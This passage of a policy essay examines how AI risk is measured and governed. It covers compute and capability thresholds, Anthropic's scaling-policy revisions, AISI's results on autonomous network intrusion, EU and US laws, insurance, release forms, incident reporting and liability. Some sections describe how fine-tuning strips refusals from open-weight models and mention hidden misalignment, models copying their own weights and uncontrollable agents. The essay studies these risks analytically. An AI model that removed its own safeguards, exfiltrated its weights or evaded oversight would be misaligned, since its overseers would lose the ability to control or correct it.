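Training compute doesn't measure what people do with a model, and it is becoming a poorer guide to ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need fewer than 4 × 10²³ three years later. Extra computing power after training can also improve results. For example, a model that solves a problem in 3% of attempts will solve it at least once in 100 independent attempts about 95% of the time. A developer that wants to avoid the rules can stop training just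 below the compute threshold, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Lists of high-risk uses, such as the one in the AI Act, classify systems by their purpose. Koessler and colleagues point out that these categories aren't risk thresholds, because the Act doesn't define them by likelihood and severity. A hiring tool that screens 50 people and one that screens five million both count as high-risk, while a harmful use that isn't on the list is left out. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", which gives vendors a reason to claim that a hiring tool only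 sorts applications. The exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people.

Capability thresholds track risk more closely, but they leave out how many people want to cause harm, whether they can use the model, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Developers can stay below a threshold by testing half-heartedly or by wording the threshold so vaguely that no result would clearly cross it.

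| Stand-in | What it measures | What it misses | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the training effort | Uses, safeguards, more efficient methods, computing power used after training | Stop just below the line or learn from a larger model's answers |
| List of uses | The purpose the provider states | Unlisted uses and the number of people affected | Redescribe the product |
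| Capability threshold | What the model can do in tests | Attackers, access, defences and the size of the harm | Test weakly, word the threshold vaguely or don't declare it crossed |

### What happened to Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has tested capability thresholds for longer than any other company. In September 2023 it became the first to publish a policy built on them. It promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain ability, and implied that it would pause if it couldn't apply them. In May 2025 it applied the stricter safeguards, which were meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with biological or chemical weapons.

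When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, it explained that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available before such studies finished.

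Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and the uncertainty was a bigger obstacle to that. A company can choose to guard against a danger it can't prove, but it has a weak case for asking competitors to take on the same burden.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting models against theft by the most capable states is now only a recommendation for the industry. The company no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risk acceptable. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI develops. Instead, it promises to publish safety goals and to report on overall risk every three to six months.

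In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund write that they were at first rather negative about the revision. They thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic would also still set its own goals and judge its own progress. They became more positive after studying the revision more closely, particularly because the public goals and risk reports make the company more transparent. They were also less worried than others about losing the pause, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would use it, and partly because the old policy allowed weaker safeguards if competitors were not using equivalent ones. They preferred an honest account of the company's constraints to a promise it wouldn't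 keep.

Anthropic's defenders also argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a good criticism, but it applies to any threshold with serious consequences if the developer does the measuring. Removing the consequences makes it easier for the developer to be honest, but it also makes the threshold less useful. Letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would address the incentive directly.

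Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This version took effect in July 2026 and was still current in December, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026).

One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, does contain a number. It can be met if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress", plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9²).

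*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on AI that improves its own successors, reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to unpublished company data, but its plausible range still ran from about 1.3 to 3 times. With the policy's ninefold baseline, that implies a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. The threshold is well inside that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether it was met. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations. Because that evidence was withheld, outsiders can't check most of what METR found informative.

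METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models had been low as of mid-July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the capability threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant to give early warning, but they show that a capability threshold can be a poor guide to the level of risk.

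A few days later, in a technical report dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document from the next day in which the company determined that it had itself met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the company can meet the threshold before any of its models does.

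On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, it had dropped its implied promise to pause. In the essay announcing the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a risk estimate is meaningful only for a stated set of safeguards, and a developer that changes its safeguards has to estimate again.

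Even in its reports on overall risk, Anthropic mostly describes likelihood in words. The headings of its August report describe severe hidden misalignment across all situations as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and its harm isn't mitigated is 0.4%. Another who reads them as 5% and 50% gets 2.5%, about six times as much. Neither figure is nearly as precise as an aviation limit, and a regulator couldn't tell which one the company meant.

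### A clear finding about ability

Tests of ability sometimes give clear results. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

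The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a connected computer without a password for the company's systems, and had to gain control of the part of the network that held its research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

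This is about as clear as a test of ability can be, but it doesn't show how likely a real company is to suffer such an attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI responding to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off, the software lacked the latest updates, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services.

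Including defenders could change the result a great deal. If a security team has a 1% chance of noticing the intruder in any hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours goes unnoticed 86% of the time (0.99 to the power of 15.4). If the chance is 10% each hour, the attack goes unnoticed 20% of the time.

| Chance of detection per hour | Unnoticed after 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Unnoticed after 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |
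|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 65% |
| 10% | 20% | 1% |

These detection rates are invented, and a model might work more quietly if it expected to be monitored. But they show why the faster model may be much more dangerous even though both succeeded in every completed run. They also cover only one part of the risk calculation. The number of attacks depends on how many criminals get hold of a model this capable without its safeguards. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

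Attackers can more easily tolerate a high failure rate when each attempt is cheap. At $168 an attempt, attacking 100 companies would cost $16,800. If active defenders stopped 95 of the attacks, each of the five successes would have cost $3,360, probably far less than a criminal could demand in ransom. Defenders therefore have good reason to act on the finding before anyone can turn it into a yearly probability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus" for all of them.

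### What the new laws leave to developers

Legislators have used company policies like Anthropic's as a template. In Europe and two US states, developers of the most advanced models must now or will soon have to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Developers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other dangers. For each one, they define tiers of risk based on model capabilities, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate may be a probability or a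 word such as "moderate". Developers must justify their criteria to the EU's AI Office, and the code sets no general figure for acceptable risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. These figures set how severe a harm must be but not how likely it may be, and the developer chooses the capability thresholds and the tests.

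The definitions can also differ within one company. In its scaling policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and covers California's definition in a separate document. An attack that killed 60 people would count under the state's law but would be far smaller than the harms the policy describes.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This threshold was qualitative, and the bill did not specify how a developer or court should measure an unreasonable risk. The version negotiated with the governor dropped the ban and follows California's law more closely. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

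| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Four dangers to assess, the stages of the assessment and a report to the AI Office | Risk tiers, most details of the tests and the criteria for acceptable risk |
| California's SB 53 | The size of a catastrophe, a published framework and incident reports, usually within 15 days | Capability thresholds, tests and acceptable likelihood |
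| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Capability thresholds, tests and acceptable likelihood |

Leaving the method open has advantages. A law that prescribed the biology tests of 2023 would now require tests that most advanced models pass. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare what companies promise with what they do, and California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. But a lax framework may be easier to comply with than a strict one. Williams and Freund worried about companies copying a weaker policy, and laws of this kind do little to prevent that.

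### How insurers have responded

Insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, so their decisions are a useful check on whether anyone can price AI risk. They can price it for some narrow systems. Since 2018, the German insurer Munich Re has sold cover that pays out when an AI product performs worse than its provider promised. The insurer can test such a product on its one task and measure its error rate.

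Some insurers have been withdrawing from broader liability cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies with AI exclusions, though one of them, AIG, said it had no plans to use them at that time. By contrast, the start-up Armilla began selling cover specifically for AI failures through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025.

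Insurers worry particularly about many customers suffering losses at the same time. For example, an insurer might cover 10,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI error in a given year. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and in 95% of years the total will be between roughly $80 million and $120 million. If all the businesses use the same model, and it fails for all of them at once in one year out of 100, the average yearly loss is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails, which could bankrupt it.

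An insurer may exclude AI because it thinks that losses are too closely linked or that it has too little data, or because it wants to sell AI cover separately. An exclusion therefore doesn't mean that the insurer thinks AI is especially harmful. Nuclear power raised a similar problem. In 1957 the US Congress limited the liability of nuclear operators, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents.

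The price of AI insurance would also be an incomplete measure of harm to the people an AI system affects. Liability insurers pay when someone makes a claim against a policyholder. An applicant who never learns that an AI tool rejected her will not make a claim, so her loss would not affect the premium.

### Reducing vulnerability instead of predicting harm

Waiting for better estimates is also a decision. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may arrive too late to prevent harm.

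Precaution is one answer to the dilemma. In its strong form, a regulator keeps a system off the market until the developer has shown that it is safe enough. Anthropic's early use of stricter safeguards was a mild form. Precaution is easy to defend when people lose little by it, as with a filter that blocks questions about making viruses and inconveniences a few biologists. People lose more when a whole model is withheld, because they might have used it to find software flaws before criminals do. No number of clean tests can prove that a risk is zero, so a regulator that demanded such proof would never approve anything. Regulators still have to judge which dangers are plausible and how much evidence is enough.

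Régis and colleagues favour a different approach, based on a guide for policymakers that three researchers developed with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Governments would reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to change course as they learn more, instead of concentrating on the probability of each harm. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from backups and treat patients without its computers is better protected against a cyberattack, whichever AI model the attacker used.

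The reasoning is easiest to follow with a division common in national security, which FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) applies to AI. It splits risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. In a simple version, the analyst multiplies the three:

expected loss = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × cost if it does

Suppose nobody knows whether a hospital's chance of being attacked this year is 1% or 50%. An attack would succeed 40% of the time, and a successful one would cost $10 million, so the expected loss is between $40,000 and $2 million. If backups and training cut the cost of a successful attack to $2 million, the hospital can know that they reduce its expected loss by 80% even though it doesn't know how likely an attack is.

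Without a reliable estimate of the chance of an attack, it is unclear whether the backups and training are worth the money. The expected saving is $3.2 million times that chance, which is between $32,000 and $1.6 million. If they cost $500,000 a year, they pay for themselves only if the chance is above about 16%. A cheap measure may be worthwhile across the whole range, but a government with a limited budget has to choose between protecting hospitals, power stations and water supplies, which requires at least a rough idea of which are most at risk.

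The chance of an attack also depends on the defences, because attackers can respond to them. If large hospitals improve their defences, criminals may turn to small clinics. Hospitals may also need years to replace old equipment, while AI models can improve much faster. One model did not solve AISI's hardest test, but its successors solved it in every completed run.

This approach also moves costs from the companies that create a risk to the people who bear it. For example, a hospital might have to pay for backups because another company's AI has made attacks cheaper. Governments could charge developers for some of these costs, but to set a fair charge they would have to estimate how much of the risk each developer had added.

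Resilience is most useful against harms that people notice and can recover from, such as a computer failure. It helps much less against a catastrophe that allows no recovery, and it does little for a woman whom a hiring tool rejects because of her sex. Savings or another job offer may soften the loss, but the employer has still discriminated against her.

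## What developers can see and change after release

Backups help a hospital recover from harm that nobody predicted. In the same way, an uncertain assessment is easier to accept if someone can notice what it missed and correct the system quickly. A rough formula shows what matters:

people harmed = people harmed per day × (days to notice + days to correct)

Suppose a flaw makes an AI hiring assistant wrongly reject 100 applicants a day. If the developer notices after 30 days and takes two more to fix the flaw, 3,200 applicants will have been wrongly rejected. Even a developer that had badly underestimated the flaw could keep this number down by acting fast, but only if it could find out about the wrongful rejections and change the assistant.

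### Collingridge's dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people tend to correct a technology's problems late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they see the effects, they depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Cities that developed around the car, for example, are hard to rebuild now that the traffic and pollution are well known.

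*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the first half of Collingridge's summary of his dilemma, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and points out that he never called it insurmountable. He wanted institutions that could adapt as evidence came in.

The second half of the dilemma seems weaker for AI, because a developer can replace a model on its own computers overnight, but the habits and businesses that form around a model change more slowly. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters can't go back to reading applications by hand within a week. Users can also resist a change. When OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

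Millions of people may use a new model within weeks, so evidence about its effects arrives quickly. But developers replace their models every few months, so some of that evidence will concern a model that few people still use.

A developer can partly avoid the dilemma by releasing a system in stages, as Amsterdam did with its pilot. Suppose a flaw harms someone once in a million uses, and the full service would have 100 million uses a day. A release to 1% of users would harm about seven people in the first week, which might be enough to reveal the flaw, while a full release would harm about 700. But a small release can't reveal harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a system, such as employers all rejecting the same applicants. Releasing in stages also helps only if the developer can still stop the release after finding a flaw.

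### Three forms of release

How much a developer can see and change depends on how it releases the model.

| | Hosted service | Built into other firms' products | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Requests and answers | At most, what the product sends to the model | Almost nothing, unless people report back |
| What it can update | The model and its filters, for everyone at once | The model, if the developer hosts it; otherwise the product's maker must install the update | It can publish a new version, which nobody has to install |
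| What it can withdraw | The whole service or one person's account | Access to a hosted model, which may stop the product from working | No copy that someone has already downloaded |

A hosted service gives the developer the most control, but its records don't show what users do with the answers, and closing an account doesn't erase what the user has already learned. Privacy also limits how much anyone can share. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three workshops on monitoring that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025, along with a review of 87 papers. It describes promises to business customers that may stop a developer from sharing activity logs, and reports that employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts, so their employer doesn't know which systems are in use.

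Correcting the model becomes riskier when another firm builds it into a product, because other software may depend on the model's old behaviour. Schnurr (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In the example, a hospital uses AI systems from several vendors. One system scores how risky an operation is for each patient, a second uses the score to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards.

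The first vendor then retrains its system to be more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may work less well even though nobody has changed it. The hospital therefore has good reason to test an update before installing it, but during testing elderly patients still get the less accurate scores.

Developers have the least control over models whose weights they have published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of release one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once published. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. If a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the framework therefore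 relies on measures by others, such as the websites that host copies. A website can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the model can upload it elsewhere.

The hiring flaw shows how much this could matter. In these invented cases the developer always notices on day 30.

| Form of release | What happens after day 30 | Wrongful rejections in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Everyone gets the correction in two days | 3,200 |
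| Built into products | Firms take 50 days on average to install it | 8,000 |
| Open weights | 60% of use moves to the corrected version after 50 days on average, and the rest never does | 19,400, with 40 more every day |

Assuming the same 30 days for all three makes open weights look better than they should, because a developer that cannot see how its model is used will probably take longer to notice a problem.

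### Why an altered model needs a new assessment

People who download a model can also change it. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model acquires most of its knowledge and skills from an enormous amount of text. In the second, which is much shorter, it learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The second stage mostly affects when the model uses its abilities and leaves the abilities in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research that calls such training a "wrapper" around what the model can already do.

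Further training adjusts the same parameters, so it can undo the refusals. Some people do this on purpose, but it also happens by accident. A bank that retrains a model on its old correspondence, for instance, gives it thousands of examples of doing what staff asked and hardly any of refusing. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data weakened a model's safeguards.

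If a bank retrains a model after release, the developer's earlier test results don't show whether the retraining weakened a safeguard. Suppose each retraining has a 5% chance of seriously weakening a safeguard, independently of the other retrainings. A bank that retrains every month then has a 46% chance of seriously weakening a safeguard at least once within a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, its tools or how people access it. A large developer can do this routinely, but a small firm may not have the tests, or may not realise that training a model to write better letters could affect its other behaviour.

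Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to assess versions of the model that don't exist yet. Tse and colleagues suggest that the developer try to remove the safeguards itself and measure what the altered model can do. They also suggest setting a lower threshold for calling an ability dangerous in an open model than in a hosted one, because the developer can't add protection to an open model later. Most people can't retrain the largest models, because doing so takes expensive computers and expert staff. But one skilled group can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

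### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that retraining can't easily remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, some of which had such safeguards. Every model, including those with the safeguards, could be altered in at least one way that made it far more willing to answer harmful requests while leaving most of its general ability intact.

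These were small models, and the test measured whether they would answer, not whether they could help someone cause harm. Still, the result is strong evidence against relying on refusals once weights are public. Hossain and colleagues also explain why earlier results looked better. Inventors of defences often reported that their methods withstood thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

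A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model then reviewed some of them. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training withstood.

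O'Brien and colleagues ran these attacks on their own method, so the caution about earlier defences applies here too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a request, for example through a search tool. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. Few users would miss detailed information on how to make a virus more infectious. But the information about software flaws that lets a model help programmers repair them also lets it help attackers, and a developer can't filter it out without making the model much less useful.

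### The case for open weights

Publishing a model's weights has several benefits for assessment. Outside researchers can study the model's internal activity, attack it with the same tools criminals would use, and check the developer's statements about it without asking permission. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, could not run the main model involved.

An open model also can't change without its user's knowledge. A hospital that has tested one version on its own computers can keep using it for years, while a hosted service might replace its model at any time. The hospital can also keep patients' records in the building. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, help defenders respond to cyberattacks without relying on a few suppliers, and spread influence over AI more widely.

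Someone with the skill, time and computing power still has to scrutinize an open-weight model, and most developers of these models keep their training data private. If researchers find a flaw, they help everyone who installs the corrected version, but they also tell attackers what to look for in copies that nobody updates.

Much of the disagreement about openness is about marginal risk, the risk a model's release adds beyond that of models already public. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Tse and colleagues cite, accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh this added risk. The case for openness is weakest for a model that goes beyond anything already public, and Tse and colleagues ask for the most testing of such models, including outside audits.

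Their framework leaves out the danger of humans losing control of AI, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. That seems too quick, because a developer can shut down its hosted agents if it notices them misbehaving, but it has no way to stop agents that run on other people's computers.

Developers can also offer a hosted version of a model before they publish its weights. In August 2026, Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, more people then got access to a hosted version, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This gave Z.AI a chance to learn from early use while it could still hold the weights back.

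### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

If a developer can't reasonably assess every altered version, the law can give that duty to whoever makes the change. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, *Article 25*, in the AI Act Service Desk's edition, makes another company the provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name on the system.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to the system, which remains high-risk.
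- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The first provider then stops being responsible for that system under the Act. Since the amendments of July 2026, the article has listed what that provider must hand over, including technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The provider doesn't have to hand over any of this if it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a warning may therefore have to assess the system without help from the company that understands it best.

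A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. Schnurr applies this test to a shop chain that bought a tool to rank applicants for junior jobs.

| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The chain also uses the tool for internal promotions, feeds it staff records and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Probably |
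| The chain uses it for applicants to all jobs, from junior to senior | Unclear |
| The chain retrains it regularly on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts its performance for different groups | Unclear |
| The chain changes the scoring weights and lowers the score needed for the shortlist | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

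Lowering the cut-off could affect more applicants than a technical change, even though the code stays the same. Schnurr also points out that providers can choose how broadly to write the first assessment. A provider that lists many future changes in advance may spare itself and its customers a new assessment later. This is sensible if the provider has tested those changes, but it could also use a long list to avoid testing them.

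General-purpose models have a separate rule. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

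A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the threshold would be a third of that, 3 × 10²⁴. A company would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens to cross it. Training it on another billion tokens, the text of several thousand books, takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 0.01% of the original training. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

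The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and presents this as a way to let firms build on existing models without excessive paperwork. For example, a shop that teaches a model its product names shouldn't have to document it as if it had built a new one. Above the threshold, anyone who modifies an ordinary model has to document only the changes, while anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties for such models.

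But the computing power used to change a model doesn't measure how dangerous the change is. The longest retraining in the filtering experiment used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models had originally learned from. Ordinary safeguards fail after much less retraining. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals with less than a six-hundredth of the computing power needed to reach the threshold.

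The guidelines are not binding and the one-third threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. An altered model in a hiring tool would still fall under the rules for high-risk systems. For other uses, there may be nobody with a clear duty to reassess the altered model.

### Who records harm

Correcting a system also depends on someone finding out that it has caused harm. Voluntary databases are the most public source of this information. Rao and colleagues list three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria for what counts as an incident, and participants in the workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The databases are likely to include a chatbot that insults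 a celebrity but omit a tool that quietly rejects a thousand applicants.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a similar duty to report to the EU's AI Office, which also expects reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to send one.

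A provider can report only what it learns about, and it may be hard to tell whether an AI system caused a harm. The reporting duty also leaves out harms that are small for each person but large in total. If an assistant's bad advice cost a million people €20 each, the loss would be €20 million, but no single case would look like a serious incident.

Developers' own monitoring can catch much smaller problems, including ones that harm nobody. It works best for hosted services and hardly at all for open-weight models. The public may never see the results, since a company has little reason to publish evidence against its own product. Rao and colleagues found that weak incentives to report were a common concern at the workshops.

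| Record | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary databases | New or striking harms that reach the news | Private harms and those nobody connects with AI |
| Compulsory reports | Severe harms with a known cause | Small harms to many people, and anything the provider doesn't hear about |
| Developers' monitoring | Frequent errors and attempted misuse of a hosted service | What users do afterwards, and copies on other people's computers |

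Statisticians can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many items are missing from both. Suppose one database contains 120 incidents, another contains 100, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains half of the incidents in the first. If being in one database doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be in the other, the second probably contains about half of all incidents, so there are about 200 in total. Together the databases contain 160 different incidents, so about 40 are missing from both.

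But databases that rely on the same newspapers don't collect independently, so they overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Harms that no newspaper reports can't appear in either list, so the method can't count them.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky a system is, because it leaves out how often the system was used. Suppose one assistant causes 40 incidents in a billion uses and another causes 10 in 50 million. The first has four times as many incidents, but the second's rate is five times as high, at 20 per 100 million uses compared with 4.

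The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × chance of harm per use × share of harms recorded

If people use an AI system twice as much and journalists become twice as likely to report each failure, the number of reported failures will quadruple, even though the system is no more dangerous. The number could also fall while the system became more dangerous, if journalists lost interest.

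Aviation authorities can calculate an accident rate by dividing accidents by flight-hours. The developer of a hosted assistant could publish a comparable figure for usage, the number of uses, ideally for each kind of task. Nobody has this number for open-weight models, because a single download may end up in a product with a million users or never be used at all.

An incident report can be useful even if it doesn't show how often a harm occurs. One clear case proves that the harm is possible and can give testers something new to look for. Several similar cases may justify an easy correction before anyone knows how common the problem is. A report can also make it harder for other companies to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the same harm.

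### Who pays for the harm

In many legal systems, someone who is harmed can claim compensation if another person failed to take reasonable care. Reed and colleagues explain that responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions people took against it. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Fraser and Suzor's requirement that one party have both knowledge and control creates a further difficulty, because the form of release may leave one party with the knowledge and another with the control.

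The developer of a hosted service can often see how the system behaves after release and change it. If the developer's records showed hundreds of wrongful rejections and it did nothing, a court could reasonably find it at fault. This might tempt a company to look less closely at its records, but courts can also ask what a careful company would have known. The publisher of open weights can't control what people do with them after release, so a claim against it would probably concern what it knew when it decided to publish.

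The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids some of these problems because claimants don't have to prove fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This could be nearly impossible for an opaque system, so the directive eases the burden of proof.

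Suppose a health app gives a patient dangerous advice about her medicine and she becomes seriously ill. She can show what the app told her but not why. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but technical complexity may still make her case excessively difficult to prove. If so, and if she shows that a defect and its link to her illness are likely, the court must presume whichever of the two she can't prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

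A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect appeared only after the product went on sale, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive restricts these defences when the manufacturer still controls the product and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others can be liable as its manufacturer.

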